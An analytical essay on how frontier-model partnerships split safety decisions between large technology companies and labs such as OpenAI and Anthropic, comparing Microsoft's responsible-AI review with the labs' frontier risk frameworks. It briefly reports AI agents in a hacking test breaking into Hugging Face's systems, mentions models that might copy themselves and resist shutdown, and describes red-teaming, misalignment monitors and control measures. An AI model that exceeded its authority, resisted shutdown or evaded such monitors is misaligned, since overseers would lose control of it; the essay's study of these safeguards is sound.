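# Whether outsourcing frontier AI models moved safety decisions from large technology companies to the labs

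## What was outsourced, and which safety decisions are in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Since 2019, several of the largest technology companies have obtained frontier models from outside developers instead of relying on their own. Microsoft turned first to OpenAI and later to Anthropic as well, Amazon backed Anthropic, and Apple connected its Siri assistant to OpenAI's ChatGPT. These buyers are incumbents, meaning large companies with established products and customers. The sellers are mostly frontier labs, companies founded to build the most capable models. When an incumbent buys a model, it leaves some decisions about the model's safety to the outside developer. Which decisions it leaves depends on what it bought and what it still does itself.

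To train a frontier model, a developer first runs a very large neural network over enormous amounts of text, code and other data, using thousands of specialized chips, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model answers people, including which requests it refuses. The result is a file of weights, and whoever holds that file can test, alter or delete the model.

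Selling a model requires none of this. A distributor sells another company's model through its own cloud or builds it into its own products, and Microsoft does both. On Azure, its cloud service, other companies rent access to a model and write their own software around it. In Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook, Microsoft chooses what the model can read and do, and what instructions it receives before the user types anything. In both cases, another company trained the model and did any safety work that went into the weights.

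### The partnerships and their present terms

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026). In return, it could put OpenAI's models into its own products, and for years Azure was the only cloud on which other businesses could get them. For part of this period, the contract also limited Microsoft's ability to build its own models instead of buying them. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it prohibited Microsoft from training models above a certain size. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to lead its AI division, told Kahn that his team could build only small language models.

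That restriction loosened in October 2025, when the companies rewrote the deal so that OpenAI could reorganize its for-profit arm. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. It kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with others. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and several of Microsoft's rights had depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. Under the new terms, an independent panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

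Under a second amendment in April 2026, Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, normally after launching them on Azure (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets that last condition as the end of the AGI clause. The relationship remains very large. According to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), agreements with OpenAI brought Microsoft about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue.

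Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic dates from 2023 and was never as exclusive. When Amazon's investment reached $8 billion, it held only a minority stake and had no seat on Anthropic's board, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, which it says depends on "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Anthropic already used more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and had over 100,000 customers on Bedrock, the Amazon service that offers models from several developers. The April deal also gave Amazon's cloud customers access to Anthropic's own platform.

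The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes a loop in which Amazon funds Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's infrastructure. Amazon had made a similar deal with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion alongside a cloud commitment of about $100 billion.

Microsoft also became a customer of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude AI models expand to Azure with $5 billion Microsoft investment* (2025) explains that Microsoft began offering Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot during 2025, but Azure customers could not yet rent the model directly. In November, Anthropic (2025) announced that Claude would be available through Foundry, Microsoft's model service, that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Amazon remained Anthropic's primary cloud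 provider. Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had since begun using its own models for some app features.

Apple's case is different because one of its suppliers is another large technology company. In June 2024, Apple announced that Siri would offer to pass some requests to ChatGPT, with the user's permission. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would build its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Any decisions Apple gave up under the second deal therefore did not go to a startup.

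### Why Microsoft relied on a small lab

Frustration with its own AI work was a major reason Microsoft originally turned to OpenAI. The company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on internal AI projects over two decades, with few achievements to show for it. A former senior executive recalled a belief inside Microsoft that AI depended on data and that the company would never catch up with Google, which had far more. Executives also came to think that a company with more than 200,000 employees and many layers of bureaucracy could not move as quickly as AI development required. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer who did most to arrange the OpenAI partnership, said in 2023 that "sometimes smaller is better."

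Scott admired OpenAI's focus. Its researchers had built a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, then dropped the project because they judged other work more promising. He also saw that people had turned down millions of dollars from bigger firms to work there. OpenAI needed far more computing power than it could pay for. Microsoft's leaders decided to tolerate OpenAI's odd structure as part of the partnership. A nonprofit board controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss the chief executive or withhold a technology it considered too dangerous.

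These reasons concern speed and talent, and they do not show that Microsoft wanted to escape its own safety checks. But the internal layers that slow a research project can include the people who ask whether a product is fit to ship, so a company that outsources to avoid those layers may unintentionally avoid some of that scrutiny too.

Microsoft's reasons for adding Anthropic were more ordinary. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only minutes before the announcement. Kahn reports that the episode left Nadella shaken and looking for ways to hedge. By 2025 many businesses also preferred Claude for complex work. Even so, Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models that summer, an idea he described as "heresy". *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh,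 2026) cites The Information for that account and describes the resulting software inside Copilot, which sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

### Six decisions in the life of a model

A safety decision is a choice to train, release, restrict, monitor or withdraw a model or product because of the harm it might do. A large technology company that builds and sells its own model can make all of these decisions itself. If its research, product and legal staff disagree, the chief executive can settle the matter. Outsourcing divides these decisions roughly as follows.

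| Decision | What the lab can decide | What the distributor can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train the model | Whether to start, how large to make it, when to stop | Whether to supply money and chips |
| How to test it | Which dangers to look for in the model, and what result is good enough | Whether to run its own tests on the model or on the product around it |
| Whether to release it | Whether anyone outside the lab gets the model, and when | Whether to offer it on its cloud or put it in its products |
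| How to configure it in a product | The model's trained behavior, and the setup of the lab's own apps | Instructions, filters, data access and permitted actions in its products |
| How to monitor use | What to watch on services the lab runs | What to watch on services the distributor runs |
| When to withdraw it | Whether to retire or replace the model | Whether to remove it from its own cloud and products |

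The division is clearest at the start, since no distributor needs to approve a lab's training run. But a lab cannot train without chips, and Kahn notes that OpenAI and Microsoft clashed repeatedly over how much computing OpenAI should get. A partner can delay a model by providing less computing, without making a safety decision. Partners probably have less power to do this now that several cloud providers compete to supply both labs.

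Testing is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because distributors do not all get the same access to models. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft retained rights to OpenAI's model weights and to the code for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. On paper, that could allow much deeper examination than an ordinary customer can do by sending in questions and reading the answers, though having these rights does not mean Microsoft has used them. Microsoft also has time-limited rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, which matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The announcement of Microsoft's deal with Anthropic mentions no comparable rights to Claude.

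Release involves two decisions. The lab decides whether to release the model at all, and the distributor decides whether to offer it to its own customers. If Microsoft kept a new GPT model out of Copilot, OpenAI could still put it in ChatGPT and, since April 2026, sell it through another cloud. A distributor that refuses a model therefore protects its own customers and reputation more than the public. The contract can also limit the lab's decision. The October 2025 terms allow OpenAI to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet capability criteria that Microsoft did not spell out.

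Configuration is where the distributor has most control. It can add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model that don't change its weights, such as hidden instructions and filters. It can also create new dangers, for example by letting a model that previously only answered questions read someone's email and send replies. The lab may have tested the model thoroughly, but not with that access. Monitoring depends on who runs the service and sees the traffic, and on what the contract requires that company to pass on.

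A distributor can drop a model whenever it likes, and Copilot's mixture of suppliers should make this easier than when every task went to OpenAI. It is less clear whether a lab can withdraw a model from a distributor's products. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, confirms that the company holds rights to OpenAI's models "for integration into our products". If OpenAI concluded that a model already in those products was unsafe and Microsoft disagreed, the published terms do not specify whose decision would stand. The 2025 announcement attaches "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's rights over models developed after AGI, but does not say what the guardrails are or who sets them.

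A partner with no formal authority over a lab's decision may still be able to make that decision very damaging to the lab. Microsoft had no vote when OpenAI's board fired Altman, but it then offered to hire him and any colleagues who wished to follow. The threat of mass departures forced the board to take him back within five days.

### Two comparisons

Whether outsourcing improved or reduced safety depends on what it is compared with. If the incumbent had built the same model itself, its own managers and testers would have made the safety decisions instead of the lab's, so this comparison isolates the change in who decides. Outsourcing can also be compared with the lab releasing the same model without a large partner. The lab decides in both cases, and the difference is the partner's influence, including its money, deadlines, reviewers and business customers.

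The answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incumbent would have spent six months checking its own model, that a lab alone would have spent one, and that the two together spent three. Outsourcing then cost three months of checking by the first comparison and gained two by the second. Someone who says that Microsoft's involvement made OpenAI more careful and someone who says that Microsoft would have been more careful on its own could both be right. (Months are a crude measure, since a short test for the right danger can be worth more than a long one for the wrong danger.)

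Neither alternative is easy to observe. Microsoft might never have built an equivalent of GPT-4, or might have done so years later. Suleyman told Kahn in 2026 that catching up with the top labs would take two to three years. But his team started late and under a contractual limit on size, so his estimate is weak evidence of what Microsoft could have done from 2019 with the same money. Incumbents that did build their own models, such as Google and Meta, are the obvious comparisons, but they differ from Microsoft in many other ways.

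The second alternative has a similar problem. Without Microsoft's billions, OpenAI might have trained a smaller model or found another rich partner, as Anthropic did. No leading lab of comparable size grew up without large outside backers, so there is no clean control. The closest available evidence probably comes from models offered both in the lab's own app and through a distributor. The weights can be the same in both, so differences in timing, filters and monitoring are easier to trace to the company selling the model. This comparison still misses any influence the partner had on the model's development before either version appeared.

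## How a large company's responsible-AI review works

Large technology companies use "responsible-AI review" to mean an internal check of a product against the company's rules on fairness, privacy, reliability, harmful content and sensitive uses. Microsoft's staff kept doing these reviews after the company began buying models from OpenAI, because Copilot is a Microsoft product whoever trained the model inside it. If Microsoft had built GPT-4 itself, its staff would also have decided how to check the model. Microsoft's process is the easiest to follow because the company has published its rules, its forms and some yearly counts.

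### The reviewers

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018 and created a responsible-AI division the next year. Its Office of Responsible AI writes policy, advises product teams on legal requirements and reviews high-risk uses. An older group, the Aether committee, advises the company's leaders on AI ethics. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists the committee alongside the engineers, researchers and testers who look for risks in products. By 2022 nearly 350 programmers, lawyers and policy experts, fewer than one in 500 of Microsoft's employees, worked on responsible AI in the division and in other units.

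A group this small cannot inspect everything, and product teams do most of the work themselves. "Champions" inside each division help their colleagues prepare for review, and a corporate vice president is accountable for the whole division. These vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. In a statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the Council as part of how it brings leaders together to make "tough calls". Scott had also championed the OpenAI partnership, so he was hardly a neutral judge of disputes about OpenAI's models, though he probably understood those disputes better than anyone else on the Council.

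Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, with about 30 members in 2020, which helped product groups apply the principles to particular designs. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The Office of Responsible AI survived, along with its rules and approvals, but Microsoft lost people who could raise a problem while a product was still being sketched out, perhaps before any rule covered it.

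### From impact assessment to sign-off

Microsoft's rules are in its Responsible AI Standard. The company published the second version in June 2022, shortly before it began building the Office Copilots (Microsoft, 2022). Its 17 goals cover matters such as fairness between demographic groups, human oversight and recovery from failures. Before development starts, a team must complete an impact assessment, a long form about what the product is for and whom it might hurt, and have its reviewers approve it. The team must update the form at least once a year, and also whenever it adds a new intended use and before each new stage of release.

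Microsoft (2022) uses an imaginary system to show teams how to fill in the form. The system predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. The system's team first lists every use it can think of, however outlandish. For example, insurers might use the predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays, or staff might turn patients away. The team records these as unsupported uses, meaning foreseeable uses that it has not designed or tested the system for.

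The team also has to ask who could lose out when the system works as intended. Low-income patients may have left hospital early because they could not afford to stay. A system trained on their records might predict short stays for similar patients and make it harder for them to get a bed. The team plans to compare predictions for low-income patients with those for other patients, and to redesign the system if it finds a disparity.

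The imaginary team then reports its system to the Office of Responsible AI as a Sensitive Use. Microsoft applies that label when foreseeable use or misuse of a product could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft also has a separate list of Restricted Uses, with specific limits on what teams may build or deploy. For a Sensitive Use, specialists in the Office work with the product team and can add requirements beyond those in the Standard.

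These requirements can change a product considerably. Smart Impression, for example, drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. After its Sensitive Use review, the feature stays off until the radiologist asks for it, and the radiologist must approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. Microsoft first tried it on 40,000 reports with more than 100 radiologists.

Outsourced models go through the same process. In 2024 Microsoft built Copilot Voice on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak. Microsoft's red teams, testers who try to make a model behave harmfully, attacked both the model and the finished product, with and without the added safeguards. One danger they tested for was that the product might imitate a real person's voice. The product team added its own check, which blocks speech that differs too much from the voices Microsoft offers. That year Microsoft's central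 AI Red Team, which works independently of product teams, also tested every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI service.

Final sign-off is relatively loose under the 2022 Standard. Product teams write their own release criteria, such as an acceptable error rate. A team that misses a criterion for human oversight does not automatically have to stop, but it consults its reviewers, and the Office too if the product is a Sensitive Use, and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. A team that cannot meet its reliability criteria must reconsider what the product is for. The Office decides how to proceed only when a Sensitive Use carries special quality requirements and the product fails them.

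Reviewers have their clearest veto at the start, because nobody can begin building until they approve the assessment. But for a product based on GPT-4, that approval covered only Microsoft's product, not the model.

### Preparing GPT-4 for Microsoft's products

The responsible-AI division was among the first groups at Microsoft to receive a copy of GPT-4. Its red teams tried to get the model to plan a bank robbery, write poetry in praise of Stalin or explain how to make a bomb. One tester asked it to play an adult trying to groom a twelve-year-old for abuse. The model was disturbingly convincing, and Sarah Bird, the head of responsible-AI engineering, ordered new safeguards.

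Banning the whole subject would have been a poor solution because a parent might reasonably ask how to teach a twelve-year-old to use condoms, though a predator's question could look very similar. Microsoft instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that OpenAI had pioneered. Hundreds of workers put questions to Microsoft's version of GPT-4, which gave two slightly different answers to each, and the workers chose the better one. Over hundreds of thousands of choices, the model learned their preferences. For instance, it learned to answer the condom question, but cautiously.

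Training of this kind normally changes a model's weights, and distributors usually leave such changes to the lab. Here Microsoft did some of the safety work a lab would do, on its own copy of the model.

Microsoft added the next layer outside the model by attaching hidden instructions, sometimes hundreds, to every user request. Some were narrow, such as one to stop responding when a user asked about explicit sexual activity. Others were more open to interpretation, such as one that allowed advice but discouraged instructions for manipulating people.

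To find gaps in the instructions, Microsoft ran copies of GPT-4 on hundreds of computers and had them talk to one another, for millions of exchanges apiece. Microsoft told each copy to make the others say something objectionable. For months, whenever one succeeded, engineers adjusted the safeguards and started again. For Bing, the first Microsoft-branded product to use GPT-4, Microsoft also used links to source websites, a limit on conversation length, and filters that could block harmful answers.

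These methods were well suited to finding things a chatbot should not say. Human testers could think of a grooming scenario, and automated conversations could cover far more variations than people had time to try. Still, adversarial conversations between copies of a model are an imperfect substitute for public use. Microsoft introduced the limit on Bing conversations only after release, when long exchanges with users had gone wrong.

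OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so the review did not cover whether the model should exist. The Standard also did not require anyone to assess whether a model could help a user make a biological weapon, or whether it might escape human control. Its goal on human oversight concerns whether the people running a product understand it and know when to interrupt it. A team could meet all 17 goals without measuring the underlying model's most dangerous capabilities.

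In its 2023 statement, Microsoft assigned the study of new capabilities in frontier models to a joint review with OpenAI, which came before Microsoft's own product review. Microsoft said it was still preparing outside tests for biological and cyber dangers, for models it might train itself. It has since published its Frontier Governance Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), it also worked over the past year with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2022 and early 2023, however, its product reviewers mostly had to rely on OpenAI and the joint process to assess such dangers.

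### The empty-shelves dispute

Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether there was a fault. During the pandemic, Microsoft tested OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, and found that requests for pictures related to covid-19 often produced images of empty store shelves. Some employees worried that these images would feed fears of economic collapse, and they recommended changing the safeguards. Others thought the concern was silly and not worth engineers' time.

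Scott and Bird released a version to a limited group of the public instead of picking a side, then watched social media and gathered feedback from users. When they saw little sign that the pictures upset people, they decided the concern was unfounded and left the safeguards unchanged. Scott defended this approach in general terms, saying, "You have to experiment in public."

That seems reasonable for pictures of empty shelves, since one such picture does very little harm and Microsoft could still have changed the safeguards later. But the absence of complaints was weak evidence about the original worry, because someone who becomes slightly more anxious about the economy after seeing a picture is unlikely to report it to Microsoft. A limited release is also a bad way to study rare or irreversible harms. If one user in a million could do something terrible with a model, a small trial would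 probably miss that user, and a larger one might reveal the danger only after the harm was done.

The dispute also shows that employees could identify a possible harm and recommend a change, but the senior executives Scott and Bird decided what evidence would settle the question.

### Google and Amazon

Google has used a similar combination of central rules, specialist reviewers and executive judgment. It published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. A central team reviewed proposed products and research, and senior executives decided the hardest cases. Later in 2018, Google said it would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the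 policy questions. In February 2025, it removed the list from its principles, so an executive who wanted to pursue such work would no longer have to argue for breaking an explicit public promise.

Amazon has disclosed less about who approves its AI products. Since 2022 it has published service cards for customers, which describe what an AI service is for and where it performs poorly. Its best-known restriction came in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, when it barred police for one year from using facial recognition in Rekognition, its image-analysis service. It later extended the ban indefinitely. The ban substantially limited a product already on sale, but it reveals little about what Amazon's reviewers could do before a launch.

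### How heavy was the review?

Calling a company "compliance-heavy" suggests that its reviewers often stop products, or at least delay them for a long time. Microsoft has turned down business on ethical grounds. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher who helped lead the Aether committee, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. Smith said in 2019 that Microsoft had refused to supply facial recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan people's faces during stops.

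Microsoft has also restricted existing products. When it released the second Standard, Microsoft (2022) said it would carefully analyze any system that claimed to infer people's emotions, and it withdrew emotion recognition from its Azure face-analysis service. Reviewers in that case could ask the fairly definite question of whether a facial expression is good evidence of what someone feels.

These examples all involve technology for watching or classifying people. It is harder to find out how often reviewers stopped a product built on a language model. The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, but the accounts of release decisions in the 2025 and 2026 transparency reports don't include the number of products that reviewers rejected or delayed. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a product team that expects a refusal may drop its idea before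 submitting it. The published cases describe products that went ahead with changes, and those are the cases a company would most like to publish.

A product team that wants a reviewer overruled formally goes to the Office of Responsible AI, and hard questions go on to the Council. Executives also had considerable power outside that process. In 2021, the head of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released its coding assistant over the objections of executives in other divisions. Those executives were not necessarily responsible-AI reviewers, so this does not prove that he could have ignored a formal refusal, but it shows that strong internal opposition was not always enough to hold back a product.

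The workload has grown quickly. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for review in 2024 and nearly 2,500, or about 48 a week, from July 2025 through June 2026. In the latter period, the Sensitive Uses program also received more than 450 submissions. The AI Red Team conducted 67 operations in 2024, about one for every 19 cases submitted that year, and more than 100 in 2025. One operation may cover several products, and product teams also do their own red teaming, but the central team evidently does not fully investigate most products.

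Microsoft has not published how long a typical review takes. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for its user, went through a Sensitive Use review because it can act on its own. The review began before Microsoft offered the agent to early customers in late March 2026. Microsoft then spent two to three months collecting feedback and checking its safeguards before the general release in June, though it may have needed some of that time for ordinary product development anyway.

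Microsoft has tried to make the process quicker for simpler products. Employees now answer a few factual questions about what they plan to release, and an automated system sends them the requirements for the product's level of risk. A "review" at Microsoft can therefore mean a short questionnaire and some standard tests, or the months of work that went into GPT-4.

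## How a frontier lab decides whether a model is safe to release

While Microsoft reviewed its products, the lab that had trained the model had to decide whether anyone outside should have it at all. Labs now make that decision with a frontier risk assessment, which tests whether a model could contribute to catastrophe, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. OpenAI publishes its rules for these assessments as the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic publishes its own as the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both labs issued their first versions in late 2023, months after GPT-4 came out, and both have rewritten them heavily since. The rules are voluntary. (OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.)

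### From a feared disaster to a threshold

An assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a disaster with the model's help, and how. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be new, meaning that nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

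OpenAI tracks three abilities that meet these criteria: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now handles political manipulation through its usage rules. It also studies some other dangers, such as a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, but has not yet set thresholds for them.

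For each of the three abilities, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds at which it must add safeguards or hold back the model. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

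Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and the other for novel ones, a division similar to OpenAI's. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage human efforts to prevent a later catastrophe. Models would cross the fourth if they could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. None of the four specifically covers cyberattacks, the category that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026, so the same model could trigger different obligations at the two labs.

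### Testing what an attacker could get

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming, biology laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

Microsoft's red teams tested how Copilot Voice might treat its users, while OpenAI's testers examine what the model could do for someone who had already bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's testers therefore use the model's most powerful settings and the best supporting software. They often test a special version that almost never refuses, because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because an attacker may later find a better way to draw the ability out.

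Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model seems to have crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could happen, the protections against it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The report covers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which take harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI might address the risk from malicious users by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious use, or limiting a powerful feature to trusted customers. It might address the risk from a misaligned model by showing that the model does not deceive people or exceed its instructions, restricting what the model can reach, or running a monitor that stops the model.

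Anthropic ties its assessments less closely to individual launches. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it adds a separate analysis. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fixed how much remaining danger is too much. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects that this isn't much of a commitment without a required level of assurance. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, because it says it cannot specify in advance which tests would be enough. It concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment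 may be very different from another's. In practice, a great deal depends on who judges the argument. The newsletter's objection seems right, though a precise number might be worse than none if nobody knows how to measure it.

### Who decides

OpenAI sends both reports to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The group cannot stop a launch by withholding its advice, because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse.

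At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

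Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

Neither policy gives distributors a vote on whether to release a model. The closest provision requires Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against the company's policy. Anthropic could therefore do a safety check on a contract to sell Claude through a large cloud company, separate from any review by the cloud company.

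Microsoft's reviewers have to approve an impact assessment before a team starts building, while OpenAI's advisory group usually judges a model that already exists. By then the lab has paid for the training, and its customers and investors may be waiting. A deadline can also leave less time for testing, as reportedly happened with GPT-4o in 2024.

### Promises to pause, and what rivals can change

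OpenAI cannot release a model rated High until its safeguards are good enough, but it can continue training the model. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research.

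Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The firm promise therefore doesn't apply in a close race, when the temptation to hurry is greatest. But Anthropic argues that this is also when a pause by one lab would gain the least time, because others are equally advanced.

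According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing protections when it made the change. It also agreed to match competitors' protections where these are more effective and cost about the same. The analysts' initial reaction was still "rather negative".

OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but if several labs adopted the same clause, each could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company in the market.

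Anthropic's own rules require its board and the trust to both explicitly approve the Risk Report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic must also publish how its models and protections compare with competitors'.

### The two kinds of review compared

| | Responsible-AI review | Frontier risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | Unfair treatment, loss of privacy, harmful content, unreliable results | Mass death, enormous economic damage, loss of human control |
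| Object tested | A product, with its instructions, data and intended users | A model, sometimes with its refusals removed, and the safeguards around it |
| Evidence | Impact assessments, error rates for different groups, red teaming, user feedback | Capability tests, expert red teaming, tests for deception, attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Who decides | Product teams and their reviewers, with senior executives for hard cases | The lab's chief executive, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic |
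| Typical blind spot | What the model could do outside the product | Smaller harms, and dangers that a particular product creates |

The hospital system that Microsoft uses as a teaching example predicts how long patients will stay. It would easily pass a frontier risk assessment because it cannot help anyone build a weapon, but it could still lead to poor patients losing their beds. An ordinary test of whether Copilot summarizes emails accurately and treats people fairly, meanwhile, would not reveal that the model inside it can break into well-protected computer networks.

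Some of a lab's safety evidence carries over to products built on its model. A model that resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages is safer in any product that reads other people's text, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved significantly at this. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, but it does not mention features that a distributor adds.

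### The first model with a Critical rating

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cyberattacks. It paused internal work that used the model but did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all other internal work with the model for risky actions.

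OpenAI was also dealing with an accident. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. No review of Copilot would have prevented the break-in, because the harm came from testing inside the lab rather than from a product.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet. It required automated monitoring of the models' actions and written reasoning, and expected staff to pause the work if they could not dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring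 used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of the new controls and let other work on Astra continue. Under a stricter reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra on August 7, because it had not yet decided what a Critical standard required. OpenAI could reply that on that date it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating. The promise still had some effect, since the company says the new security work brought great cost and delays.

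OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended on several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers (programs that detect signs of misuse), and applied tighter limits to accounts that looked risky. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later. Separate monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it if it seemed to exceed its authority.

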